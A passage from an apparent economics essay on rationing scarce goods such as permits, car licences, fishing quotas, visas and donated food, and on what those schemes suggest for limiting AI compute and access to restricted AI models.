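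These licences become expensive to trade when there are many places to protect, because a factory whose smoke reaches five towns needs five kinds of licence. Montgomery also examined simpler licences to emit a given quantity, but those achieve the lowest total cost only if they are first allocated in certain ways, and sometimes no such allocation exists. So when harm depends on who holds a licence, the first allocation can affect total cost even if trade is free.

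A compute regulator would have a similar difficulty, because a developer might be careful about biological weapons but careless about cyberattacks, and officials would have to rate every developer on every danger. A cruder method is to allow trade only among permit holders who do about the same harm, as Los Angeles did when it stopped coastal plants from using inland permits. Developers that had passed a common safety audit could trade with one another, which would give the rest a financial reason to pass it.

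### When a permit hurts a rival

The harm may also fall on other bidders. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, analysed sales in which everyone who does not get the good suffers a loss that depends on who does.

Two hostile countries might each gain 10 from owning a weapon and lose 30 if the other owned it. Each would pay up to 40, of which 10 is for using the weapon and 30 is for keeping it from the enemy, so the winning bid would mostly reflect fear. After the sale, one country would have gained 10 and the other lost 30, leaving them 20 worse off together, before counting what the buyer paid.

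A ruthless seller could earn more by keeping the weapon. If the seller threatened to supply the enemy of any country that refused to pay, each of the two countries would pay up to 30 to prevent that. The seller could therefore collect 60, compared with 40 from a sale. Jehiel and colleagues prove more generally that when the harms are much larger than the buyers' own valuations, the seller earns the most by selling nothing and collecting payments anyway. Even if a government auctioning compute never made such threats, it could easily make the related mistake of treating high bids as proof that the compute will do a lot of good.

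Low participation can be misleading too. Jehiel and Moldovanu (1996) found in *Strategic nonparticipation* that some bidders do best to stay out of such a market, even though staying out does not protect them from the harm of a rival's win. Suppose three developers want a block of permits. The first would gain 10 from winning but lose 30 if the third won. The second would gain 20 and does not care who else wins. The third would gain 15 but lose 20 if the first won. If all three bid, the first will go up to 40 to stop the third, the third will drop out at 35, and the first will win. If the third does not bid, the first no longer needs to block it and will bid no more than 10, so the second wins and the third avoids losing 20.

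Rivalry also affects resale. In the earlier example, if firm B loses $30 of business for every extra permit that firm A holds, B will want at least $50 for the first permit it sells, and only five permits will be sold. A $30 fee would have the same effect, but no official has to set one here because B accounts for its own loss when it sets its price.

This works only when there is a single seller. If B refuses to sell and a third firm sells to A instead, B loses business anyway, so it might as well have sold. Lost business is also a poor measure of harm to society, since customers who leave B for a better model are better off. Sellers will consider damage to their own market share but ignore danger to the public. In frontier AI, where a few developers compete closely, permit holders might refuse many useful trades even if the law allowed them. A ban on sales would then cost less than the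 textbook gain of $400 suggests.

### Car licences in Beijing and Shanghai

The best evidence on how much harm misallocation does comes from two Chinese cities. Since January 2011 Beijing has given out new car licences by lottery, about 20,000 a month at first, and winners may not transfer them. Shanghai auctions its licences, about 10,000 a month in the early 2010s. In March 2013 the average bid there passed 92,000 yuan, more than the price of many small cars.

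Li (2018), in *Better Lucky Than Rich?*, compared Beijing's licence lottery with Shanghai's auction. The lottery produced no prices, so Li inferred what Beijing's drivers would have paid for a licence. Li used monthly sales of 1,769 car models from 2008 to 2012 in Beijing, Shanghai and two nearby cities without quotas, together with surveys of buyers' incomes, and assumed that the cities' car markets would have followed a common trend if none had rationed licences. To check the model, Li compared its market-clearing price for Shanghai in 2012, 53,020 yuan, with the actual lowest winning bid, about 52,800 yuan.

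Li's 2014 working version gives a detailed breakdown for the 259,800 licences that Beijing issued in 2012 and counts harm over 15 years of driving.

| Billion yuan | Lottery | Auction |
|---|---|---|
| Value to licence holders | 5.4 | 48.4 |
| Harm from congestion, pollution and accidents | 33.0 | 40.2 |
| Net | −27.6 | +8.1 |

The lottery captured only 11% of the value that an auction would have, because someone who would have paid 200,000 yuan had the same chance as someone who barely wanted a car. It did reduce the harm from driving, since people who would pay most for a licence tend to be richer, drive further and choose cars that burn more fuel. Lottery winners drove about 17,760 kilometres a year, compared with about 19,800 for the people who would have won an auction. The reduction in harm saved 7 billion yuan, but misallocation cost 43 billion. The published version of the paper lowers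 the net loss to 30 billion yuan, nearly $5 billion, for that year.

The lottery was an expensive way to reduce harm, and the city could have done so more cheaply by issuing fewer licences. Li estimated that the best quota was about half the actual one. Compared with auctioning the full quota, auctioning that smaller number would have reduced harm by 19.3 billion yuan and cost licence holders 13.5 billion in lost value. A regulator who thinks permits do too much harm should usually lower the cap before interfering with who holds them.

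Still, Beijing's drivers resemble one another far more than AI developers do. The average auction winner would have done only about 22% more harm than the average lottery winner. On the 2014 figures, the lottery would have matched the auction only if that difference had been six times as large. A developer with poor security that loses control of a dangerous model could easily do more than six times the damage of a careful one, in which case a lottery could be better than an auction.

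*The Welfare Cost of Beijing's Lottery Policy* (Qin, Quan and colleagues, 2023) provides a partial check on Li's result, using a survey that asked 937 lottery entrants what they would bid in an auction. The abstract puts the gain from switching to an auction at about 32 billion yuan, close to Li's figure, although the introduction also mentions 20 billion. The two results agree only loosely, because people who had lost the lottery said they would bid just 10,000 yuan on average, while Li's model has a clearing price of 82,210 yuan. The survey's total is large partly because there were so many losers, 2.6 million in 2016.

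The loss in Beijing comes from combining a lottery with a ban on transfers. If winners could sell their licences, they would sell to the people who wanted them most.

### The race to use a shared cap

A government can also cap a total without giving anyone a share of it. For decades, fisheries officials set a limit on the season's catch, let anyone with a boat fish, and closed the season when the fleet reached the limit. A fisherman who waited for better weather or a better price lost fish to other boats.

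Alaska's halibut fishery is the classic case. In 1975 the season lasted about 125 days. More boats joined, with better equipment, and by 1980 officials had to close the season after about 25 days. Knapp reports in *Initial Effects of the Alaska Halibut IFQ Program* that by the early 1990s the fleet was catching the whole year's limit in two or three 24-hour openings. EDF's *United States Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fixed Gear Individual Fishing Quota Program* puts that catch at about 43 million pounds. EDF is an environmental group that campaigns for individual quotas, but nobody disputes that the season had become very short.

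The cap did its job, in the sense that it limited the catch. The waste was in what people spent to get a larger part of it. Suppose that ten boats compete for fish worth $1 million, and that each boat's share of the catch equals its share of the fleet's total spending on speed. Every owner will keep spending until another dollar brings in only one dollar's worth of extra fish. With n boats and a catch worth V, each owner spends

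V(n − 1)/n²,

which here is $90,000. The fleet as a whole spends $900,000 to catch $1 million of fish, and each boat gets the tenth that it would have had if nobody had spent anything.

In 1995 Alaska gave each halibut boat owner an individual quota, a fixed share of the permitted catch. Owners no longer had to hurry, and officials could leave the season open from March to November (17 March to 7 November in 2012, according to NOAA Fisheries). Knapp's survey of Alaskan fishermen found that crews became smaller, which saved owners money and put some crew members out of work. Boats could also deliver fish throughout the season, so they sold more of it fresh.

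One fishery could be a special case. In *Slowing the race to fish*, Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017) tested more fisheries by matching each US fishery that had adopted individual or group quotas, known as catch shares, with a similar fishery that had not, and comparing how the length of the season changed. The analysis covered 39 fisheries, according to Mongabay's *Protecting fish and fishers* (2017). On average, catch shares slowed the race to fish.

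Catch shares did not always slow fishing where boats catch several species, according to *New evidence that catch shares slow the “race to fish”* (NOAA Sea Grant, 2017). Fishermen sometimes caught the cheaper species faster than before, to leave more time to fish carefully for the valuable ones. Similarly, if a limit covered several kinds of AI compute, a developer with a guaranteed allowance for its largest training run might rush through smaller projects first.

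A shared cap would be a particularly bad way to slow AI. Suppose a country allowed 100 units of frontier training a year on a first-come, first-served basis. Every developer would want enough chips to use as much of the 100 units as possible in January, and would start training before its safety tests were ready. The yearly total would stay within the cap, but the developers who hurried most would do the most training. The token bucket shared by a group of firms has the same weakness, unless each firm also has its own bucket.

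### How much of the benefit comes from trade?

Alaska's quotas were individual and, within limits, tradable, so the longer season doesn't show which feature mattered. In theory, the race ends once each boat has its own share. In the ten-boat example, giving each owner a tenth of the catch saves the whole $900,000 even if nobody can sell a quota. Trade adds a different benefit by letting owners of efficient boats buy out owners of inefficient ones.

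Researchers have tried to separate the two by looking at whether fish stocks survive. *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) uses records from 1950 to 2003 for 11,135 fisheries, of which 121 had adopted individual quotas or close variants. It counts a fishery as collapsed when its catch fell below a tenth of its historical maximum. By 2003 about 27% of the fisheries had collapsed, and the rate among those with quotas was about half that of the others.

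Costello and colleagues think fisheries with quotas collapse less often because a fisherman with a secure share of the catch has a reason to care about next year's fish, and so to support a sensible limit instead of lobbying for a higher one. But governments might have introduced quotas mainly in fisheries that were already healthy. When Costello's team compared fisheries in the same ecosystems or with related species, the gap in collapse rates shrank from about 14 percentage points to about 7. They also found that each extra year of quotas offset the half-point annual rise in collapses seen in fisheries without them.

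Two years later, *Economic Incentives and Global Fisheries Sustainability* (Costello, Lynham and colleagues, 2010) acknowledged that other studies had both supported and challenged this finding. Most of the challenges came from researchers with data on the amount of fish in the sea, a better measure than the catch. Several found that quotas made catches steadier but had no clear effect on average stock size.

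*Tragedy, property rights, and the commons* (Isaksen and Richter, 2018) points out that the 2008 study could not separate the effects of tradable quotas, non-tradable quotas and a plain limit on the total catch. Its own data cover about 170 national fishing zones and 800 species over more than 50 years. It found that fisheries that adopted quotas had already been doing better than the rest, which would exaggerate the benefit of quotas. After adjustment for income, population growth and other differences, quotas still lowered the probability of collapse by about 7 percentage points. The effect took more than ten years to become clear.

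They then estimated the effect of each kind of quota separately, with three sets of adjustments.

| Adjustments | Tradable quotas | Non-tradable quotas |
|---|---|---|
| Few | −9.4 points | −4.3 points |
| Moderate | −8.0 points | −6.2 points |
| Many | −7.4 points | −4.5 points |

On these estimates, non-tradable quotas achieve about half to three-quarters as much as tradable ones. In most of the comparisons, the difference could be due to chance. It could also arise because countries that permit trade have better courts or fisheries inspectors. Chile is the only country in the data with both kinds of quota. The pattern there is similar, with 11 points for tradable quotas and 6.6 for non-tradable ones, but it is based on just 25 fisheries.

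If trading quotas does help fish stocks, the reason may be political. Owners can sell their quotas for more when buyers expect plenty of fish in future, so they gain today from rules that protect the stock. Isaksen and Richter mention the counterargument that fishermen who rent quotas from absentee owners may feel less responsible for the fishery.

For compute, the political effect is harder to predict. Owners of saleable permits would lose money if the government issued more permits or abolished the scheme, so they would have reason to defend a tight cap. A developer whose permits had no resale value would have less to lose if the government loosened the cap, and might gain from the extra compute. However, the owner of a saleable permit would have no financial reason to care whether the buyer would use the compute safely.

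The fishing evidence therefore strongly supports assigning individual shares and gives weaker support to letting people trade them. It is little help in estimating how much money trade saves, because a fish stock can be equally healthy whether the cheapest or the most expensive boats catch the fish.

### No way to adjust to surprises

Even a perfect allocation of permits would become inefficient as firms' needs changed. Suppose that two similar firms each hold 50 permits, and each expects an extra unit to be worth 100 − q dollars when it already has q units. The first then finds a promising new method, which raises its value to 120 − q, while the second loses customers and its value falls to 80 − q. An extra unit is now worth $70 to the first firm and $30 to the second, so a sale of 20 permits to the first would gain them $400 in total. If permits cannot be sold, the firms lose that gain.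 Officials could not have avoided this loss with a better first allocation, because nobody knew which firm would need more.

Firms that expect surprises will ask for more permits than they plan to use. They also cannot hedge by agreeing now on a price for permits they will need later. A developer planning a large training run two years from now has to commit to a data centre long before it knows whether it will be allowed to use the centre fully.

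Frequent auctions would solve part of the problem. If the government sold permits every month and forbade resale, a firm with a new idea could bid at the next auction, and only permits already sold would be stuck with firms that had less use for them. Shanghai forbids buyers to transfer a car licence, or the car itself, during the first year. Alaska allows halibut quota to be resold, but only to people who received quota at the start or have worked more than 150 days as crew in a US fishery. Trade still reduced the number of quota holders from about 5,500 to 4,420 within a few years.

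### No price for the regulator to watch

A ban on resale also removes the market price that officials need for a price floor, or for a rule that releases extra permits when the price gets high. Regular auctions would still provide a price, but it would reflect only what bidders expected on the day of the auction.

Where officials neither auction permits nor allow resale, they have to judge scarcity from the number of applicants, a number that can badly mislead them. Li estimated that Beijing was issuing about one licence for every five people who would otherwise have bought a car that needed a new licence. But by the end of 2013 the odds of winning the lottery were about 1 in 100, because the pool also contained everyone who had lost earlier draws and many people who entered in case they wanted a car later. Qin and colleagues report that by the end of 2019 the pool had 3.34 million entrants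 for about 6,000 licences a month, and the chance of winning was below 0.2%.

An AI regulator that gave out permits for free would receive a similar flood of applications. Firms could request twenty times as many permits as were available when they would pay for only twice as many as were available, and the regulator could not tell this from the number of requests.

### Hoarding and waste

People who cannot buy a permit when they need one try to get it early. *The Dynamic Efficiency in Resource Allocation* (Liu, Li and Shen, 2020) found that Beijing households entered the lottery for car permits at least four years earlier, on average, than they would have bought a car without the quota. This distorted timing accounted for more than half of the lottery's total welfare loss. Looking only at who wins in a single year therefore leaves out most of the loss.

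Officials often respond to hoarding with a use-it-or-lose-it rule. A Beijing lottery winner has six months to register a car, and anyone who lets the licence lapse can't enter again for three years. Someone who wins four years before they need a car therefore has a strong reason to buy one immediately. Owners who scrap a car can keep the licence for its replacement but can't sell it, so they gain nothing by giving it up. Singapore avoids this problem by refunding owners for the unused years of their permits.

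Suppose a regulator cuts a developer's next allocation by one permit for every compute permit it leaves unused. The developer then has the same reason to run its chips needlessly as when free permits depend on past use. It could run meaningless calculations, but an extra experiment on its next model would cost about the same and might teach it something. The rule would then speed up the research that the cap was supposed to slow. Without the rule, the spare permits would go unused, which would deprive other firms of compute but would not weaken the limit on pace.

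### Black markets

When resale is banned, other people may be willing to pay far more for a permit than it is worth to its holder, so both sides have a reason to break the law. Economists have estimated that people illegally traded at least 11% of Beijing's licences, and that the costs of doing so used up between 61% and 82% of the gains. Before these estimates, Li judged in 2014 that illegal transfers were unlikely to be common because the registered owner remains liable for fines and accidents, though there were already reports of black-market prices of around 200,000 yuan.

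The two-firm example shows how so much of the gain can disappear. Suppose that disguising each sale and risking discovery costs A and B $24 per permit. They will trade eight permits and gain $256 before costs, but spend $192 of that, or 75%, on evading the law. If sales were legal but carried a fee of $24 per permit, the firms would still trade eight permits, and the public would receive the $192.

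Illegal trade is even worse if the ban on sales was meant to protect safety. If each permit causes $30 more harm when A holds it, moving eight permits to A adds $240 of harm for a private gain of $64 after costs. Officials would also have a false record of who was using the compute, so they would not know which firm to inspect.

Some ways around a ban on permit sales are legal. A developer that cannot buy a rival's permits could buy the whole company, or pay the rival to run the computation and hand over the results. Chip owners already rent out computing time through the cloud. A ban would have to cover all of these to keep compute from going to the highest bidder.

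## How can a scarce good be shared out over time without a price?

When users cannot pay for a scarce good or resell it, a regulator can share out each new batch by queue, by lottery, or by giving users a budget of credits to bid with. These methods are meant to avoid the misallocation and hoarding that follow a ban on resale. They differ in whether applicants gain by exaggerating, how much effort is wasted, and how well the good reaches those who need it.

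### Queues

Suppose a government gives 100 free units of compute to the first 100 people in a queue. Two hundred people want one unit each, and they value it at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $200. People arrive earlier and earlier until the wait costs the last person served about $100, which is five hours for someone whose time is worth $20 an hour. *A Theory of Rationing by Waiting* (Barzel, 1974) treats waiting as a kind of price that nobody receives. The units are worth $15,000 to the people who get them, but those people give up $10,000 worth of time waiting. If the government had sold the units for $100 each, it would have had $10,000 to spend.

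Arbatskaya, Mukhopadhaya and Rasmusen (2001) point out in *The Parking Lot Problem* that queuing can destroy the whole value of a good. If 100 people each value a unit at $150 and there are 100 units, nobody needs to queue and together they gain $15,000. If one more person wants a unit, they all compete for a place until the time each spends waiting is worth $150, and the gain disappears. The economists advise suppliers unsure of demand to provide far more than the average number of users needs. A regulator trying to limit AI can't take that advice, because the shortage is deliberate.

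Applicants in a queue don't have to report any information, so they have nothing to lie about. But a queue favours people who place a low value on their time. Someone who values a unit at $80 and an hour of their time at $10 will wait five hours for it, while someone who values the unit at $150 and an hour at $50 will not.

AI companies would join a waiting list instead of standing in line, so the main drawback would be delay. A developer might keep paying for staff and a half-empty data centre while it waits for chips, or reach the top of the list after its project has become obsolete. These losses would not add any safety, since the release schedule already sets how fast compute becomes available.

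Che and Tercieux (2023) found in *Optimal Queue Design* that, under a mild condition, the best design is to admit people until the queue reaches a certain length, serve them in order of arrival, and not tell them their position, because people who learned that they were far back might leave. A limit on length keeps waits short, but it turns away anyone who arrives when the queue is full, however great their need.

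### When waste is better than chance

A lottery avoids the burden of waiting but does not account for need. *Optimal Mechanism Design and Money Burning* (Hartline and Roughgarden, 2008) compares lotteries with contests in which applicants prove their need by accepting some waste, such as delay or pointless computation.

Suppose two people want one unit, which is worth v₁ to the first and a smaller amount, v₂, to the second. In a contest, the first person wins by bearing a cost of v₂, because the second gives up at that point. This leaves a net benefit of v₁ − v₂. A lottery gives an average benefit of (v₁ + v₂)/2, so it is better whenever v₁ is less than three times v₂. With values of $100 and $60, the contest leaves $40 and the lottery $80. With values of $100 and $20, the contest leaves $80 and the lottery $60.

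For larger groups, the answer depends on how values vary. Let F(v) be the share of people whose value is below v, f(v) the density of people at v, and x(v) the chance that someone with value v gets a unit. Hartline and Roughgarden show that the average benefit per person, after wasteful costs, is the average of

x(v) × (1 − F(v))/f(v).

In the example with 200 applicants, the fraction equals 200 − v, so it is smaller for people who value the good more. Favouring those people therefore reduces the total benefit, because they have to waste so much to prove their need. Favouring people with low values would not work either, because everyone would claim a low value. The best rule is to ignore value and draw lots.

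The result reverses when a few people need the good far more than everyone else. Suppose 10 of the 200 applicants value a unit at $1,000 and the other 190 at $10. A wait that costs $10 is then enough to ensure that all ten get one.

| Net benefit from 100 units | Values from $0 to $200 | Ten at $1,000, the rest at $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Sale, counting the revenue | $15,000 | $10,900 |
| Lottery | $10,000 | $5,950 |
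| Queue | $5,000 | $9,900 |

In the worst case for a lottery, only one of 100 applicants has any use for the single unit available, and that person wins it 1% of the time. The loss from the best wasteful contest grows only with the logarithm of the number of applicants.

Hartline and Roughgarden assume that the organiser knows how much each applicant loses from a given delay. A compute regulator would rarely know that, but it could impose a requirement that is useful in itself, such as a demanding set of safety tests that developers must complete before applying. Those with little need for compute would drop out, and the public would benefit from the tests. But large companies could afford the tests more easily than small ones, so the developers who remained would not always be those with the greatest need.

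### The H-1B visa lottery

The United States uses a lottery to allocate H-1B visas, which let employers hire skilled foreign workers. Congress caps new visas at 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with a US master's degree or higher, and exempts some employers such as universities. Since 2020, employers have first submitted a short electronic registration for each worker, originally for a $10 fee. The immigration agency, USCIS, then draws registrations at random, and only employers with a selected registration can apply for a visa.

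Several employers could register the same person, and each registration was a separate entry in the H-1B lottery. According to USCIS's *FY 2024 H-1B Initial Registration Period Updates* (2023), eligible registrations rose from 269,424 for fiscal year 2021 to 758,994 for 2024. Registrations for people who had more than one rose from 28,125 to 408,891, which accounts for 78% of the increase. Some of these people had several real job offers, but USCIS suspected that many employers were working together to improve a worker's odds.

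The first draw for 2024 selected 110,791 registrations, so each had about a 15% chance. Someone with five registrations had about a 55% chance that at least one would win. If everyone had entered five times, nobody's odds would have improved.

The Department of Homeland Security's *Improving the H-1B Registration Selection Process and Program Integrity* (2024) changed the H-1B visa draw to select people instead of registrations, so each person had the same chance however many employers registered them. Registrations fell by 38% in the first year. Gujarat Samachar's *US data shows 26.9% drop in H1-B visa registrations* (2026) reports that they fell again the next year, and that the average number of registrations per person fell from 1.06 to 1.01.

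| Fiscal year | Method of selection | Eligible registrations |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | By registration | 269,424 |
| 2022 | By registration | 301,447 |
| 2023 | By registration | 474,421 |
| 2024 | By registration | 758,994 |
| 2025 | By person | 470,342 |
| 2026 | By person | 343,981 |
| 2027 | By person, weighted by wage | 211,600 |

The change removed the reward for duplicates, but the odds of selection still didn't depend on how much an employer needed the worker. The Department of Homeland Security's rule *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025), which took effect in February 2026, gives each person between one and four entries, depending on how the offered wage compares with local wages for the same occupation. If a person with one entry has a 10% chance of selection, a person with four has about a 34% chance.

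Registrations then fell by 38.5%, and 17.7% of those selected were in the lowest wage category, according to The Pioneer's *H-1B visa registrations drop 38.5% in FY 2027*. Other changes also contributed to the fall. A presidential proclamation in September 2025 had imposed a $100,000 payment for new workers hired from abroad. Mondaq's *Analyzing The FY 2027 Lottery Data* adds that a rise in the registration fee from $10 to $215 had made employers more selective. The effect of the weights is hard to isolate because USCIS had not published selection rates by wage level when National Law Review's *Weighted Odds* (2026) appeared in July.

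Weighting again gives employers a reason to exaggerate, because they can improve their odds by promising a higher wage or naming a workplace where the same salary ranks higher. USCIS therefore requires the later visa application to match the registration, and it can refuse or revoke a visa if the employer changed the terms after winning (Mondaq's *FY 2027 H-1B Lottery*). In August 2026 the government proposed moving closer to a price by charging a fee of $103,265 on every application under the cap (Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026)).

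A lottery for compute, or for early access to a restricted model, would be more prone to duplicate entries than a lottery for individuals, because a company can set up a subsidiary in a few days, while a person can't easily obtain a second identity. Officials would have to count all companies under common control as one applicant and check who was financing the other applicants. They could weight the draw by safety record instead of money, but would then have to verify those records.

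### Bidding for donated food

Feeding America, a US charity, distributes donated food to about 200 regional food banks. Until 2005 it ranked them by need and offered each truckload to the food bank at the top. A refused load counted against a food bank as much as an accepted one. Prendergast (2016), in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, recalls that Idaho's food bank was offered potatoes when it already had a warehouse full. Feeding America could estimate poverty in each region, but it did not know what each food bank had in stock, because food banks got most of their food from other sources.

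Prendergast, an economist, helped to design the replacement, the Choice System. It uses an artificial currency called shares, which food banks can spend only on food in the system:

- Each food bank receives shares in proportion to the need in its area.
- Food banks submit sealed bids twice a day, and the highest bidder for each truckload pays its bid.
- Food banks can save unspent shares indefinitely.
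- Every night, Feeding America redistributes the shares spent that day, again according to need.
- Smaller food banks can borrow shares without interest, and repay them with at least half of their later allocations.

Food banks can also bid below zero, down to minus 2,000 shares, and so receive shares for taking food nobody wants. They can sell food from their own donors for shares, with a 10% tax. The system was still running in late 2025, when KBIA's *How Feeding America uses auctions to distribute donations to food banks* (2025) described a Missouri food bank winning a truckload of snacks for 3,000 shares.

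With shares, Feeding America sets each food bank's budget and the food bank chooses how to spend it. If food banks had bid with dollars, those with rich local donors could have outbid those in the poorest areas. Food banks wanted very different things, with some saving up for expensive food and others buying large amounts of cheap food. On Prendergast's early estimates, food banks would give up 116 pounds of fresh produce for one pound of pasta.

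Prendergast (2022) estimates that reallocation raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year. Food banks saved another $16 million a year by getting food from nearer sources. Small food banks obtained 72% more pounds of food per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition. Donations also rose by more than 100 million pounds. The timing suggests that the new system helped, but there was no comparison group to show how much they would have risen without it.

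Altmann, in *Choice by Design*, analysed 26,617 auctions from 2014 to 2017, including the losing bids, and simulated the outcomes under the old system. He estimates that the Choice System is as good as having 32.7% more food, and that it leaves about 88% of food banks better off. Under the old system, food banks were roughly three times as willing to accept whatever they were offered, because they didn't know when the next offer would arrive.

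About 36% of the gain in Altmann's simulation comes from letting food banks show how strongly they want a load. Another 48% comes from offering many loads at once, so food banks can compare them. A compute regulator could get some of this second benefit by deciding on each month's requests together instead of one at a time.

If the goal is to limit pace, artificial currency has an important advantage over permits that firms can save. Total use surges when firms use saved permits, but spending saved shares only changes who gets the food, because the amount offered each day does not depend on how many shares people hold. A compute regulator could therefore let laboratories save credits for years and still release exactly 100 units a month.

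### Why repetition discourages exaggeration

Suppose two laboratories share a machine that only one can use each day. Each day, each laboratory's work is equally likely to be urgent and worth $100 or routine and worth $20. If the operator gives priority to urgent work, both laboratories will always say that their work is urgent. The operator then has to toss a coin, and the machine produces an average of $60 of value a day, compared with $80 if the laboratories told the truth.

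Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, solve this by giving each user a fixed number of claims. Over 100 days, each laboratory must claim urgency exactly 50 times. If the other laboratory claims urgency half the time, a claim raises a laboratory's chance of getting the machine from 25% to 75%. That increase is worth $50 on an urgent day and $10 on a routine day, so a laboratory that uses a claim on routine work gains $10 now but gives up $50 later.

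The budget won't match the facts perfectly. A laboratory with 54 urgent days has to describe four of them as routine. But random variation matters less over a longer period, and the share of false claims shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of rounds. For this example, the average shares are:

| Rounds | Claims that the budget forces to be false |
|---|---|
| 4 | 19% |
| 10 | 12% |
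| 100 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 0.4% |

Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that with enough rounds, every equilibrium gives users close to the benefit they would get if everyone told the truth. They assume that needs in one round are independent of needs in the next, and that the organiser knows how often each kind of need arises. If only 20 of 100 days were urgent, a budget of 50 urgent claims would encourage a laboratory to exaggerate its need on 30 days.

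Users must also be patient, because a saved claim is worth little to someone who doesn't care about the future. A laboratory that discounts each round by 1% behaves roughly as if it had 100 rounds, while one that discounts each by 50% behaves as if it had two.

Groups of users might coordinate their claims, for example by taking turns saying "urgent". Jackson and Sonnenschein's full version checks whether a group's claims follow the pattern that independent needs would produce, and replaces suspicious claims with random ones. That check becomes reliable only after many rounds.

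Artur Gorokh, Siddhartha Banerjee and Krishnamurthy Iyer extended the idea from fixed claims to credits, an artificial currency. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) describes their method, in which a planner estimates how much each user would spend in a series of auctions with real money and gives the user about that much in credits at the start. The planner then runs the same auctions in credits. A credit spent today is not available tomorrow, so users treat it much like money.

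This fails if the planner's estimate is wrong. A user with too many credits can bid extravagantly, and one with too few has to bid low even when its need is great. Credits also become worthless after the last round, so users have a reason to spend everything as it approaches. Feeding America avoids this by having no final round.

Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer later showed that credits can guarantee each user a certain level of benefit even when nobody knows the pattern of demand. *Robust Pseudo-Markets for Reusable Public Resources* (2023) adapts that result to resources that one user occupies for a while and then returns, such as machines in a computing cluster.

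### University clusters and frontier laboratories

A public research cluster shared by universities meets most of these conditions. Suppose 40 universities submit 10,000 jobs a month. Each research group makes many requests, and the operator can tell from past years' records how often the group needs large jobs or quick results. Most groups expect to use the cluster for years, so they have reason to save credits. Two groups could agree not to bid against each other, but they would gain little with so many other bidders.

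Demand would be partly correlated across groups, because many researchers rush to finish experiments before the same conference deadlines. Credits would still help, since groups with flexible work could save theirs for a quieter week. New groups would have no record, so the operator could start them with a standard budget and adjust it later. As at Feeding America, budgets could reflect the operator's view of need, for example with extra credits for universities without their own machines.

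Now suppose five frontier developers compete for permission to carry out one very large training run every six months. Over five years, there are only ten rounds, and each developer can expect to win two. No one has a reliable record of what such a run is worth, because each is larger than the last or uses new methods. The developers' needs are also not independent from round to round, since a developer that wins one round may need compute less in the next, while its rivals need it more urgently to catch up.

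Impatience is an even greater problem. A developer that expects the next model to give it a lasting lead has no reason to save credits and would bid everything now. Its rivals might do the same to stop it, so high bids would mostly reflect fear, as they would if a weapon were being sold to one of two enemies. With only five bidders, a few could also easily agree to take turns winning, and ten rounds would be too few for a statistical check to catch them.

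Dividing large runs into monthly allowances of compute would create more rounds, but the developers would still be few and impatient. Officials could also offer several goods at once, such as training time and earlier delivery of chips, so that developers have to reveal their priorities within a single round. *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (2026) studies a system like this, in which buyers divide credits among several goods and cannot save or transfer them. But developers that wanted only training time would put all their credits toward it, and officials would not learn which of them needed it most.

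Officials could instead check what developers claim. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) proposes audits for cases where the planner doesn't know the pattern of needs well enough to set budgets. Audits are too expensive for a cluster operator to investigate 10,000 jobs a month, but a regulator with five applicants could examine each proposed run in detail and bar a developer from the next round for misrepresenting its plans.

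## Does access to an AI model behave like a permit?

A carbon permit is used up once it covers one tonne of emissions, but a company can copy and run a finished AI model, which is a file of numbers called weights, any number of times. A developer that opens a model to only 50 organisations does so by choice, because adding another would take only some computing time from the others. Access still resembles a permit in some ways, particularly when users reach the model through accounts that the developer controls.

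### Scarcity and control

Running a model for users takes chips, so a developer can ration either the right to use a model or the amount of use. In April 2026 Anthropic opened a model called Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) offered them up to $100 million in free usage and set a later price of $125 for every million tokens (fragments of text) that the model writes. At that price, the full $100 million would pay for 800 billion tokens of output, or an average of 16 billion for each of about 50 partners. Limiting the amount of use does little to prevent harm that takes only one user, such as a criminal finding a single way into a bank.

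A developer that keeps a model's weights and serves users through accounts can switch an account off in minutes, but once it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model on their own chips and the developer can never take them back. A regulator that has issued too many permits to buy chips can't switch the chips off, and they keep working for years. Anthropic, for example, relaxes some of its models' restrictions for people it has vetted who do security work. The terms in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) allow it to narrow or withdraw that access whenever it sees activity that breaks its policies.

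### Saving, selling and leaking

Firms cannot bank access to a model and use it all at once later, as they can with permits. Suppose a security firm earns an extra $50,000 a week from a model that its rivals lack, and the developer opens the model to everyone after nine weeks. A firm that starts immediately earns an extra $450,000, while one that waits four weeks earns $250,000. A better model from another developer would end the advantage even sooner. Users therefore have a strong reason to start immediately, so unused access does not build up.

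Users can store the model's output. An attacker with two weeks of access could compile a list of unknown software flaws and exploit them a year later, even if the account had since been closed. Limiting the number of users each month therefore doesn't limit how many attacks happen that month.

Anthropic also prevents approved users from selling their access. Approval applies to one account and doesn't carry over to a company's other accounts. The two higher levels of the programme allow at most 75 and 25 people. But a security firm can apply for permission to sell services in which its own staff use the model and the customer receives only the finished work. OpenAI has a similar arrangement, and ITPro's *OpenAI expands 'Daybreak' cyber program* reports that direct access stays with its partners. So a small hospital that would never pass the vetting can still get its software checked. This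 recovers some of the value lost by banning resale, although approved firms can charge more because few others offer the service.

Some of the benefit reaches people who pay nothing. Mythos Preview found a serious flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use, and the repair protects all of them once their makers install it. Other spillovers, such as distillation, undermine the limit. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers, and users of the new model need no account with the original company. According to ChatAI's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Restricted Mythos 5 Model* (2026), Anthropic's later public model diverts some requests that look like attempts at distillation. Each new group of users makes these attempts harder to spot, because a developer can spread its questions over more accounts.

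### GPT-2 in 2019

The first well-known staged release was of the weights of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that could write several plausible paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it published a series of versions over nine months, each with more parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) than the last.

| Date in 2019 | Largest version published |
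|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion |

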